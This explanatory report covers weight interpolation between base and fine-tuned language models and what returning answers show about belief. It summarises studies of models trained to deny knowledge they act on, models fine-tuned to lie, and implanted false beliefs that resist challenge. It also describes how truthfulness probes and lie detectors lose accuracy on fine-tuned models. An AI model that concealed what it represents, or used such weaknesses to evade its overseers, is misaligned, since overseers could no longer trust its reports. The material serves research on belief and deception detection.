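# Moving fine-tuned language models back toward their base weights, and what returning answers show about belief

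## Base weights, fine-tuned weights and the line between them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, usually on a narrower set of data. Developers use it to give a model a style or a speciality, or to correct something it used to say. It changes the numbers inside the model, called weights, but not the model's design. Anyone who has both the old and the new weights can therefore calculate the difference between them, add only part of it to the old weights, and run the resulting in-between model. If the training replaced an old answer with a new one, the old answer comes back at some point as that part gets smaller. Researchers have mostly built in-between models for practical ends, such as recovering skills that fine-tuning damaged, but these models also bear on whether a model that gives a new answer has come to believe it or has only stopped giving the old one.

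### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of the weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that each layer multiplies its input by. Training runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted what came next (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

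The base model here is whichever checkpoint the fine-tuning under study started from. Many developers use "base" more narrowly, for a model that has only learned to continue raw text, and call it an "instruct" model once further training has taught it to follow requests. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, tried both kinds as starting points when they adapted two open models to Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling. When they started from an instruct model, this report counts that model as the base.

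Full fine-tuning may move every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base weights and learns an addition to some of the matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains a tall, thin matrix B (d rows, r columns) and a short, wide matrix A (r rows, k columns), then adds their product:

W′ = W + s·BA

Here s is a constant that the developer sets before training, and r, the rank, is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 7.61 billion weights. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) count 20.19 million trained numbers in a rank-8 LoRA for this model, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the model's own total.

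The pair of small matrices is the LoRA adapter. Their product has the same shape as W, so a developer can add it to the base weights and get an ordinary checkpoint with the original dimensions, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes. An adapter is therefore a difference between two checkpoints. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) states that the scaled product BA is exactly the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones.

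### The task vector and the retained fraction

String all the weights of a model out into one long list and call it θ. The task vector, a term from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, is the entry-by-entry difference

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

where θ_ft stands for the fine-tuned weights. Adding a multiple of τ to the base weights gives a whole family of models, one for every value of α:

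θ(α) = θ_base + ατ

The retained fraction α is the share of the fine-tuning change that the model keeps. For example, suppose a model has three weights, with θ_base = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and θ_ft = (2.4, −1.6, 0.7). The fine-tuning change is then τ = (0.4, −0.6, 0.2).

| α | θ(α) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (1.8, −0.7, 0.4) | past the base model, on the far side |
| 0 | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | the base model |
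| 0.5 | (2.2, −1.3, 0.6) | halfway |
| 1 | (2.4, −1.6, 0.7) | the fine-tuned model |
| 1.5 | (2.6, −1.9, 0.8) | beyond the fine-tuned model |

Choosing α between 0 and 1 is called interpolation, and choosing it outside that range is called extrapolation. Negation means subtracting a task vector, either from the model it came from or from another with the same architecture. Values above 1 can be useful. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), a method for training video models to keep track of changing scenes, averages the updates from two training runs, then searches for the best strength for adding that average to the model. On both models tested, a strength of 1.3 gave the lowest counting error on held-out clips.

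Notation in this literature is inconsistent, so a reader comparing papers has to check it each time. Huang and colleagues use α as above. Ilharco and colleagues write λ for the same multiplier, as do Guerra and colleagues, who use α for something else. Their α divided by the rank gives the LoRA constant s. *LARA* (2026), which proposes small add-on modules, has a similar multiplier, γ, which runs from 0 to 3 in its experiments, but it scales what the modules add to the model's internal signals and leaves the weights unchanged. Song and Zheng's survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the line between two models as (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. Here α has the same meaning as above if θ₁ is the base model, but if θ₁ is the fine-tuned model, an α of 0.3 is a retained fraction of 0.7.

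LoRA adapters are easy to scale incorrectly. To keep a fraction α of an adapter's change, one must multiply the product BA by α. Multiplying B and A by α separately gives (αB)(αA) = α²BA, so an experimenter who meant to keep half the change would keep only a quarter, and an old answer that appeared to return at 0.5 would have returned at 0.25. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) works through this error for a blend of two adapters, where it also creates cross terms, products of one adapter's B with the other's A, that belong to neither training run. For a single adapter, one can avoid the error by multiplying each factor by √α, as Huang and colleagues do. For a blend of two, square roots correct the coefficients but leave the cross terms.

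### Why a straight line is a reasonable thing to follow

A model halfway between two working models is not guaranteed to work, and if the two were trained separately from scratch, it generally does not. The hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Unit 17 in one network therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, and averaging them mixes unrelated things. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts from the base model's own arrangement and usually moves the weights only a little. Song and Zheng regard this shared starting point as the most important reason why blending language models succeeds. They also bound the loss at the midpoint when both models are near the bottom of their loss. It exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between the models,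 where L caps how quickly the slope of the loss can change, so the guarantee is tighter when the models are closer.

That guarantee is about loss, which is averaged over a lot of text. The model's answer to a particular question can still change somewhere along the line, even if the model predicts text well at every point.

Fine-tuning takes a winding route from base to fine-tuned weights, and its saved checkpoints generally lie off the straight line between them. Going back along the line therefore does not retrace the training, and α = 0.5 is not the model as it stood halfway through. When Huang and colleagues plotted skill at the new task against general ability along both routes for the same models, the two curves bent in opposite directions. A straight line also suits only methods that add something to the weights. Orthogonal fine-tuning rotates the weight matrices, and the straight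 line between the two endpoints passes through matrices that are not rotations of the original, so Huang and colleagues scale the rotation instead.

A task vector can also be added to weights other than the ones it came from. In one set-up, Guerra and colleagues trained an adapter on a raw-text model and then attached it to the instruct model of the same family. The formula still works, but α = 1 no longer gives a model that training produced. Adding τ back to its original weights is the useful case for studying what fine-tuning did to a model's answers.

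### From logits to an answer

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each possible next token it computes a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens after a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, and the base model gives Paris a logit of 5, Madrid 2 and London 1. Their probabilities are then 94, 5 and 2 per cent after rounding. If fine-tuning changes the logits to 3, 5 and 1, Paris falls to 12 per cent and Madrid rises to 87 per cent.

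In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a model on harmless falsehoods makes it misbehave more widely. For one of their datasets, they instructed a model to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned models with LoRA on the questions and answers alone. One of the answers puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. In the running example, the base model answers "Paris" (the original answer) and the fine-tuned model answers "Madrid" (the trained answer). The question comes from the dataset, but the logits used with it here are invented.

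The answer margin puts the contest between them into one number:

m(α) = log P(Paris) − log P(Madrid)

with both probabilities taken from the model θ(α). A positive margin means that the original answer leads. For answers of a single token the softmax totals cancel and the margin is just the difference between the two logits, so in the invented figures it is 3 for the base model and −2 for the fine-tuned one.

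The return point is the largest retained fraction at which the original answer again outranks the trained one. If the margin fell in a straight line from 3 to −2, it would reach zero at α = 0.6, and Paris would lead everywhere below that. Real margins may not be linear and may cross zero several times, in which case the return point is the first return reached when moving down from the fine-tuned model. Testing α in steps of 0.1, as Guerra and colleagues did, locates the return point only to within 0.1.

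### What the margin depends on

Most answers are longer than one token. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. Longer answers tend to score lower just because they are longer, so *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a method for scoring the factuality of claims, divides the sum by the number of tokens. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) keeps the plain sum and compares the true answer with the strongest of several false ones. Sums and averages can rank answers differently. For example, a two-token answer at −1 per token has a higher sum than a four-token answer at −0.6 per token (−2 against −2.4), but a lower average. The same pair of answers could therefore have two different return points, depending on which score is used.

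A positive margin also does not show that a model knows a fact, so a small lead for the original answer is weak evidence on its own. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) tested a model before teaching it facts about small towns, with every name replaced by a code it could not have seen before. The model answered 2.4 per cent of the training questions correctly, but it ranked the right answer above a wrong one in 58 per cent of comparisons, with a slightly positive average margin. The researchers attribute this to weak biases toward certain structures and types of answer.

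The question format matters even more. Besides letting their fine-tuned models answer freely, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gave them held-out questions with six lettered options, the true answer and five increasingly absurd false ones. They rotated the options through all the letters and averaged the probability each option received. The models' free answers were about as wrong as their training data, but the models still preferred the true answer among the lettered options. A return point therefore depends on the question format as well as the model. The same model may have lost the original answer when tested with free answers, yet still prefer it when tested with lettered options, in which case there is nothing to return.

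All this assumes that the base model had the original answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested that assumption for a second set of experiments, on single news and encyclopedia facts. They used a probe, a simple classifier that scores statements as true or false from a model's internal signals, and kept 12 of 20 candidate facts. The other eight concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no earlier belief for the false version to displace.

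With a fact that passes such a test, the old answer is certain to come back, because at α = 0 the model is the base model. This would happen even if fine-tuning had wiped out every trace of Paris from the network. Any fine-tuned model also "contains" its base model as one term in the sum θ_base + τ, but that is just as uninformative. Only where on the line the answer comes back, or how abruptly, could be evidence for suppression (the model kept the old answer but stopped giving it) and against belief revision (the new answer took its place). If "Paris" reappears with most of the fine-tuning still in place, it may have been there all along, or removing part of the change may have put it back.

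## Suppression, belief revision and in-between belief

Suppose a model has been fine-tuned to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. If fine-tuning only suppressed the answer "Paris", the model's original belief should still affect some of its other answers. For example, when a user asks which language to practise before a trip to the tower, it might recommend French. A model that had come to believe the new answer would recommend Spanish. Fine-tuning taught neither recommendation directly, so the model's recommendation is better evidence about its belief than a second answer about where the tower is.

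### Three conditions and what they predict

Suppose a base model gives one answer and its fine-tuned version has learned another. In suppression, the fine-tuned model stops giving the original answer but still represents it as true and relies on it elsewhere. In belief revision, the new answer replaces the old one in what the model says, infers and represents. In-between belief is a stable mixture of dispositions, some fitting the old answer and some the new, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is simply right.

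| Test | Suppression | Belief revision | In-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Madrid" | "Madrid" | "Madrid" in some or all settings |
| Lettered options | Paris often keeps the higher probability | Madrid has the higher probability | Depends on wording and setting |
| Reasoning about something else | Recommends French | Recommends Spanish | French in some tasks and Spanish in others, repeatably |
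| Truthfulness probe | "In Paris" scores as truer | "In Madrid" scores as truer | Close scores, or scores that vary with context |

The direct question cannot separate the conditions, since a fine-tuned model may say "Madrid" in all of them. The prediction for lettered options is the least certain, because picking a letter is also a way of answering, and thorough training against "Paris" could change the model's choice of letter without changing what it relies on elsewhere. The most useful test is which answer the model relies on when it reasons about another topic, provided the training data did not cover that topic.

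Suppression in this sense need not be deliberate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green might still believe it is not green, might now sincerely believe it is, or might have learned the reply as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting a falsehood. A model with such a reflex would still reason as if the sky were blue, so it counts here as suppressing the original answer, although it is not lying.

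Cooney and colleagues also trained models to use a fact in their inferences while denying that they knew it. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B learned to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form, "allée". When a user asked about gender directly, it replied that it had no information. On new tasks where gender mattered only in passing, the models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the gender they had learned in 78 per cent of cases on average. The models acquired this belief in training, so it was not an original answer that training had suppressed, but the pattern is what suppression would predict.

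### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The in-between condition rests on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) argues that believing something is nothing more than matching, well enough and in the right respects, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief, which he calls a dispositional stereotype. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The dispositions in a stereotype can concern behaviour, conscious experience or inference, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes.

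The dispositions in the stereotype for a belief all hold only if other things are equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may deny having any when a thirsty guest asks. This does not count against his believing that the beer is there, because the departure from the stereotype has an excuse and is limited, ending when the guest leaves. Schwitzgebel considers making such limits a general rule for excuses but decides that it would add little, since calling a departure harmless already implies that it does not spread. We still have to judge how wide a range of circumstances the departure covers and how much those circumstances matter. Suppression in a language model resembles Joe's denial, so an investigator has to find out how far the model's denial spreads.

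Other cases have no such excuse. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when speaking of a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel argues that one could know everything about Ellen and Geraldine and still be unable to class them as believers or non-believers, and that once their dispositions are fully described, there is no further fact about what they "really" believe. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he takes the same view of people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not.

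Schwitzgebel distinguishes these cases from middling confidence. Geraldine is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, which differs from being unsure about a coin toss. The answer margin from the Eiffel Tower example shows the difference. Suppose one model has a margin of 0 in every setting, while another has +3 in half of them (about 20 to 1 for Paris) and −3 in the other half (about 20 to 1 for Madrid). Only the second resembles Geraldine, but both average 0, so an experimenter who reports only the average cannot tell them apart.

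Schwitzgebel also describes a more ordinary mismatch, in which people recognise a fact, or answer a yes-or-no question about it correctly, but cannot produce it when asked an open question. This happens often, and his example is the surnames of his college acquaintances. A model that picks "Paris" from a list but says "Madrid" when asked an open question might therefore be in a state closer to poor recall than to concealment.

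This account is hard to apply to language models because Schwitzgebel regards conscious experience as part of the stereotype, and nobody knows whether models have it. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he proposes a substitute, "belief*", that leaves experience out. A model that believes* something should consistently output it, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. It should also frequently do so when the matter is relevant to other things it is writing, for example when it supports an inference. Under suppression, the model has lost the disposition to assert the original answer but still has the disposition to use it in inferences.

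Schwitzgebel attributes to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum the objection that the account is unscientific. In their view, a science of belief should define belief by the mental architecture that produces behaviour and experience. Schwitzgebel replies that such research is worth doing but yields a science of humans, or of mammals, whereas a general account of belief should also be able to cover aliens and machines with quite different internal structures. He compares belief to extraversion. Finding the brain circuits behind human extraversion would be interesting, but a creature with different circuits and all the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

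The dispute affects how much evidence from inside a model can show about what it believes. For a dispositionalist, internal signals matter because they help to predict what the model will do. Representationalists hold, as Schwitzgebel puts it in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, that a person believes something when the right kind of representation plays the right kind of causal role in their thinking. Even on their view, showing that a network believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would require both finding a representation of that claim in the network and showing that the network uses it.

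### The same false answer from two kinds of training

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, whose trivia data supplied the Madrid example, tried to produce models that give the same false answer with different degrees of belief. They used Qwen3.6-27B and the 12 facts that had passed their test of prior belief. For each fact they wrote 120 questions, ranging from requests for a short explainer to practical tasks. In the Brexit set, one user wants to plan a weekend in Paris from London and another asks whether a phone plan's EU roaming still applies.

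The base model then answered the questions under different system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. For the "instructed-false" data, the prompt gave a false claim, such as that Remain won the 2016 referendum, and instructed the model to answer questions about the topic incorrectly, based on that claim, and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the "immersive-false" data, the prompt described a world in which the false claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. A third set gave the true outcome as a control. As with the trivia data, the researchers deleted the prompts before fine-tuning.

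The two kinds of false answers differed only slightly. A classifier that counted words distinguished them with 89.3 per cent accuracy on facts it had trained on, but only 59.6 per cent on a new fact, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

To measure belief, the researchers used a linear truthfulness probe. As a model reads a statement, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights so that statements they know to be true score higher than statements they know to be false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues define the surviving belief in a fact as

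surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where the statements are about the fact in question and s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text, which makes different facts comparable. For example, if statements that the UK left the EU average 1.2, statements that it stayed average 0.4, and s is 0.5, the surviving belief is 1.6. If fine-tuning moves the averages to 0.3 and 0.8, it becomes −1.0, and the probe now ranks the falsehood above the truth. (These figures are invented.)

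All the models asserted the falsehood on held-out questions. The immersive data left most of them with surviving belief below zero. With the instructed data, surviving belief varied from fact to fact, and the more a model's activations still favoured the truth, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, with Pluto as an outlier. Immersive data caused less misalignment than instructed data on 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers suggest that asserting something while representing it as false causes the misalignment. Surviving belief cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the immersive models were less misaligned at the same level of surviving belief.

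Taken alone, these results fit the definitions, with instructed data producing something like suppression and immersive data something like revision. The first half of the same study makes them harder to interpret. It fine-tuned models on whole subjects (mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules), using five grades of wrong answers, from subtle slips to nonsense. These are the models that gave wrong free answers but still preferred the truth among lettered options. The probe's results matched neither pattern, as the more wrong the training answers were, the less well it distinguished answers of that grade from true ones. For the same models, then, the lettered options suggest suppression while the probe suggests partial revision.

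The link with misalignment also changes direction. The most misaligned models were those whose activations separated truth from falsehood least in the whole-subject experiments, but most in the single-fact experiments. Training on more than a thousand wrong answers across a subject may disturb the signals a probe relies on in a way that changing one fact does not, but this is a guess. For the single facts, the researchers inferred belief from the probe alone, so an immersive model with a negative score might still pick the truth from a list, as the whole-subject models did. It would then not fit the definition of revision.

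These experiments also provide little evidence about inference. The training questions already covered consequences such as roaming charges and travel plans, so a model that answers questions about those as if Britain had stayed in the EU may only be repeating what it learned. A better test would ask about a consequence that the training data left out.

### How far an implanted fact spreads

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran tests of that kind in *Believe It or Not*. They measured "belief depth", which is whether a model uses a new fact in related tasks (generality), maintains it when challenged (robustness), and represents it the same way as things learned in ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Some were plausible news events from just before or after the model's training data ended. Others were subtle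 technical errors, and some were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers compared three methods. Prompting put the falsehood in a system prompt, the most effective of 20 written by another model, and did not change the weights. Mechanistic editing used a technique called AlphaEdit to rewrite the weights that link a subject to an attribute. For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model turned a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood is true into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, of about 500 tokens each. The researchers then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

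For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests of generality included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the implanted facts in tasks like these, except for some of the egregious facts. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest.

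The researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models abandoned the implanted facts under this pressure. Document-trained models kept affirming all but some of the most implausible ones, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. When Qwen3-32B deliberated for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in 10 per cent of cases or fewer.

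In side experiments, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, down to paraphrases of a single description. The models then did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required inference. Narrow training can evidently change what a model asserts without changing much of what it infers. The number of distinct documents also mattered for implausible facts. For one of them, replacing 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones cut the share of open-ended answers that agreed with the falsehood from 80 to 50 per cent.

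Labelling every document as synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Training on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend did prevent belief, and the models gave true answers again once the researchers removed the instruction for testing. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had removed their instruction before training, so their models had no cue to tie the false answers to. A model may therefore learn the same sentence, "Remain won", as part of a role or as a standing answer, depending on what accompanies it in training.

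Slocum and colleagues also tried a rank-1 adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows. For the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in the earlier example, rank 1 means 8,192 trained numbers, against 524,288 at rank 64. The rank-1 adapter implanted beliefs much less well after one pass through the documents, but strongly after ten. Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix changes, and a change in one direction can still be large, so a low rank does not show that an adapter has only altered what the model says.

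These tests may have missed some evidence of in-between belief, because a judge model sorted each response as closer to the truth or to the falsehood, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones. A score of 80 per cent also doesn't show whether a model wavers on every question or firmly holds the truth on some and the falsehood on others.

### What a truthfulness probe can establish

On a standard probe, a base model with a persuasive prompt can look as if it has revised its beliefs. In the same study, Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. In both the document-trained and the prompted models, it mostly scored the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. But prompting does not change the weights, so the prompted models still had the original answer, and they often went back to it when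 challenged.

A stricter version did better at catching falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true facts they had not implanted. They then trained probes, called adversarial probes, to separate true from false, and tested each on a fact left out of its training. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only events implanted by training on documents: all of those from after the model's training data ended, and three of the five from shortly before.

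When such a probe succeeds, it shows a detectable difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, but that difference need not be disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined what one of the probes responded to and found signals for true and false, for hypothetical scenarios, and for how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that.

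Even a probe that tracks truth doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions, which had been further trained to act as assistants. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements with a "not" in them. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models didn't use it in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers. Nobody had trained those base models to hide anything, so a mismatch between a probe's findings and a model's answers is not enough to show suppression.

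Laubrock traced the repair by copying internal states from one version of a model into another and watching how the answers changed. From the middle layers onward, the states that carried the repair were at the positions after the statement, where the model computes its answer from the preceding text. In earlier layers, the states at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. Unlike a probe score, this kind of intervention can show that a model uses a representation.

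Lie detectors, which judge whether a model believes what it has just said, can also be less accurate on fine-tuned models. Cooney and colleagues tested them first on models prompted to lie and then on models fine-tuned to lie. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing gives 0.5. The median for a widely used type of activation probe fell from 0.85 on the prompted models to 0.52 on the fine-tuned ones. A new probe, which reads activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, produced one of the same behaviours, which suggests that fine-tuning itself caused at least part of the drop.

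A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. Testing a lie detector requires models that are known to be lying, and establishing that a model is lying already takes some kind of lie detector.

A probe can show that a fine-tuned model still contains information about the original answer, in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can recover. Researchers can also use probes to rank facts or training methods, if they apply the probe in the same way to each. A failed probe does not show that the information is gone, since the model may store it in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can recover. To find out whether the model relies on the information, researchers need tests of inference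 or interventions.

### A model that divides its beliefs by task

A model might learn to answer "inverse cube" when asked for the law of gravity, but not apply that law consistently. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. The model might use an eighth in essays about the solar system but calculate a quarter in physics exercises.

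The example is invented, but Slocum and colleagues found a similar case. Their gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

The exercises suggest suppression, since the model relies on the original answer when it is not asked about the law directly. An essay that only restates the inverse cube law is consistent with suppression, because it is a long direct answer. But if an essay works out consequences that the training documents never mentioned, such as how the tides would differ, the model is also inferring from the falsehood, and suppression no longer fits. Revision does not fit either as long as the model answers the exercises with a quarter, the result under the inverse square law.

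Before concluding that the model has an in-between belief, one should check whether its behavior can be excused, as Joe's was. The essays might be a kind of role-play. To test this, one could tell the model, as Slocum and colleagues did, that its training included something false, and ask it to write the essay again from first principles. If it now argues that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, the falsehood was limited to a way of writing, and suppression is the better description. The exercises need a similar check, because the base model will have seen many worked problems in which doubling the distance gives a quarter, and it may reproduce that step without drawing on any general view about gravity. Schwitzgebel lists this as a common pattern in people, "modularized believing", in which someone fits a belief's stereotype within a narrow practical skill but departs from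 it elsewhere. His example is a driver who knows exactly when to turn the wheel to enter her driveway but could not say when she does it. Exercises in an unfamiliar form would show how far the model's skill extends.

If the division survives both checks and persists across rewordings and repeated runs, the model is in between believing the inverse square law and not believing it. A teacher who uses it to mark homework could reasonably say that it believes the law, while an editor who uses it to write essays could reasonably say that it doesn't. On Schwitzgebel's account, neither is overlooking a further fact that would settle the question.

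Such a model also has no single return point. In the exercises, the original answer already leads with all of the fine-tuning in place, but in the essays it would return only after part of the fine-tuning was removed.

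## Partly undoing fine-tuning by interpolating weights

An experimenter finds a return point by running a sweep, which means asking the same questions of a series of models with weights between the fine-tuned and base weights. Researchers have run sweeps on writing style, skills such as arithmetic, and memorised numbers, and the old behaviour came back at a different rate in each case.

### Running a sweep

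The experimenter should first check that the base weights are the ones the fine-tuning started from. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, in *Audit Before You Merge*, found public LoRA adapters that did not match the version of their base model, with nothing to warn the user. With such a mismatch, the model at α = 0 is not the fine-tuned model's starting point. They also found adapters whose updates were close to zero, so changing α would change the model very little.

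The next step is to choose which values of α to test. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026), a study of which problems are worth training a reasoning model on, used five values from 0 to 1. Guerra and colleagues used ten and repeated the series for each training checkpoint they tested. A finer grid requires no new training, only more time to run the questions.

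For each α, the experimenter adds that fraction of the change to the base weights and asks the resulting model every question in the same words. It is better to record the log-probabilities of the two competing answers than to keep only the text the model writes. Guerra and colleagues compared their models' answers with reference answers using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. That suits long answers about drilling reports, but "The tower is in Madrid" closely resembles "The tower is in Paris", so a similarity score could largely miss the difference that matters, which the answer margin measures directly.

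A margin can also shift because the model is breaking down. Each model on the line therefore needs a test of general ability, and a common one is perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. With invented figures, a small sweep on the Eiffel Tower question might look like this:

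| α | Margin of Paris over Madrid | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.75 | −1.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | +0.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.25 | +2.6 | 9.1 |
| 0 | +3.0 | 9.0 |

Paris becomes the more likely answer somewhere between 0.75 and 0.5, so the experimenter would test a few more models in that range. Perplexity improves slowly and steadily, so a broken model is unlikely to explain why the margin changed sign.

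Researchers need a separate curve for each question to tell whether original answers return suddenly or gradually. The overall share of returned answers can rise gradually even when each answer returns suddenly. For example, if 100 answers each flip abruptly, at values of α spread evenly between 1 and 0, the share rises in a straight line.

When researchers use a sweep to choose α, the value that scores best on one set of questions may be ahead partly by luck. Liu and colleagues chose their α on a separate set of calibration problems. For each of the four nonzero values, they calculated an upper confidence limit on the share of previously solved problems that the model would now get wrong, and they made the limit stricter because they were testing four values at once.

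### Why the models in between usually work

Two sets of weights are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. The usual measure is the loss barrier, or how far the loss on the line rises above the losses at its ends. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, credit the measure to Frankle and colleagues (2020).

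Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, one on positive sentences from film reviews and the other on negative ones. They then moved the weights in steps from those of the negative model to those of the positive one. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, stayed stable throughout. After the words "The movie was", favourable next words became steadily more probable and unfavourable ones less probable.

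To test whether the shared starting point mattered, the researchers took DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer model, and trained a second model with the same architecture from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. Interpolating between the two failed. Perplexity rose along much of the line between them, and wherever it dropped below its values at the ends, the text had become much more repetitive. Scores for correct grammar peaked at both ends. The two models' weights were far apart, whereas fine-tuning DistilGPT-2 on positive reviews had moved its weights only slightly.

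The two models had also learned from different text, so this experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the starting point. But the failure is what one would expect if hidden units in the two networks do not correspond. It also matters for the choice of control, because a broken model can get a good perplexity score on its own output if that output is repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Testing on text that people wrote avoids this problem.

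Rofin and colleagues explain the success of interpolation between fine-tuned models by the small size of the change. Close to the base weights, any smooth measurement of a model is approximately linear in the weights. If that holds for the answer margin all the way from base to fine-tuned model, then

m(α) ≈ (1 − α)·m(0) + α·m(1)

and setting this to zero gives the return point:

α* = m(0) / (m(0) − m(1))

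The margins of 3 and −2 from the Eiffel Tower example again give a return point of 0.6. If the margin after fine-tuning were still −2, a base margin of 8 would give 0.8, and a base margin of 1 would give 0.33. Under this approximation, the return point depends only on the margins at the two ends, which an experimenter could measure without building any model in between. An early return may just mean that the base model strongly favoured the original answer. A sweep adds information only where the real margin departs from the straight line, as it does when an answer flips abruptly.

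### How quickly old abilities return

Researchers first moved models back toward their base weights to repair them. Fine-tuning an image model on one kind of picture tends to make it less reliable on other kinds. In 2021 Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT, which recovers some of the lost reliability by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same operation to "patch" a model. The developer fine-tunes the model on a task it does badly, then interpolates back toward the original weights to preserve its accuracy on other tasks. In both methods, developers tune α for a good compromise and have no reason to record the value at which any particular answer changed.

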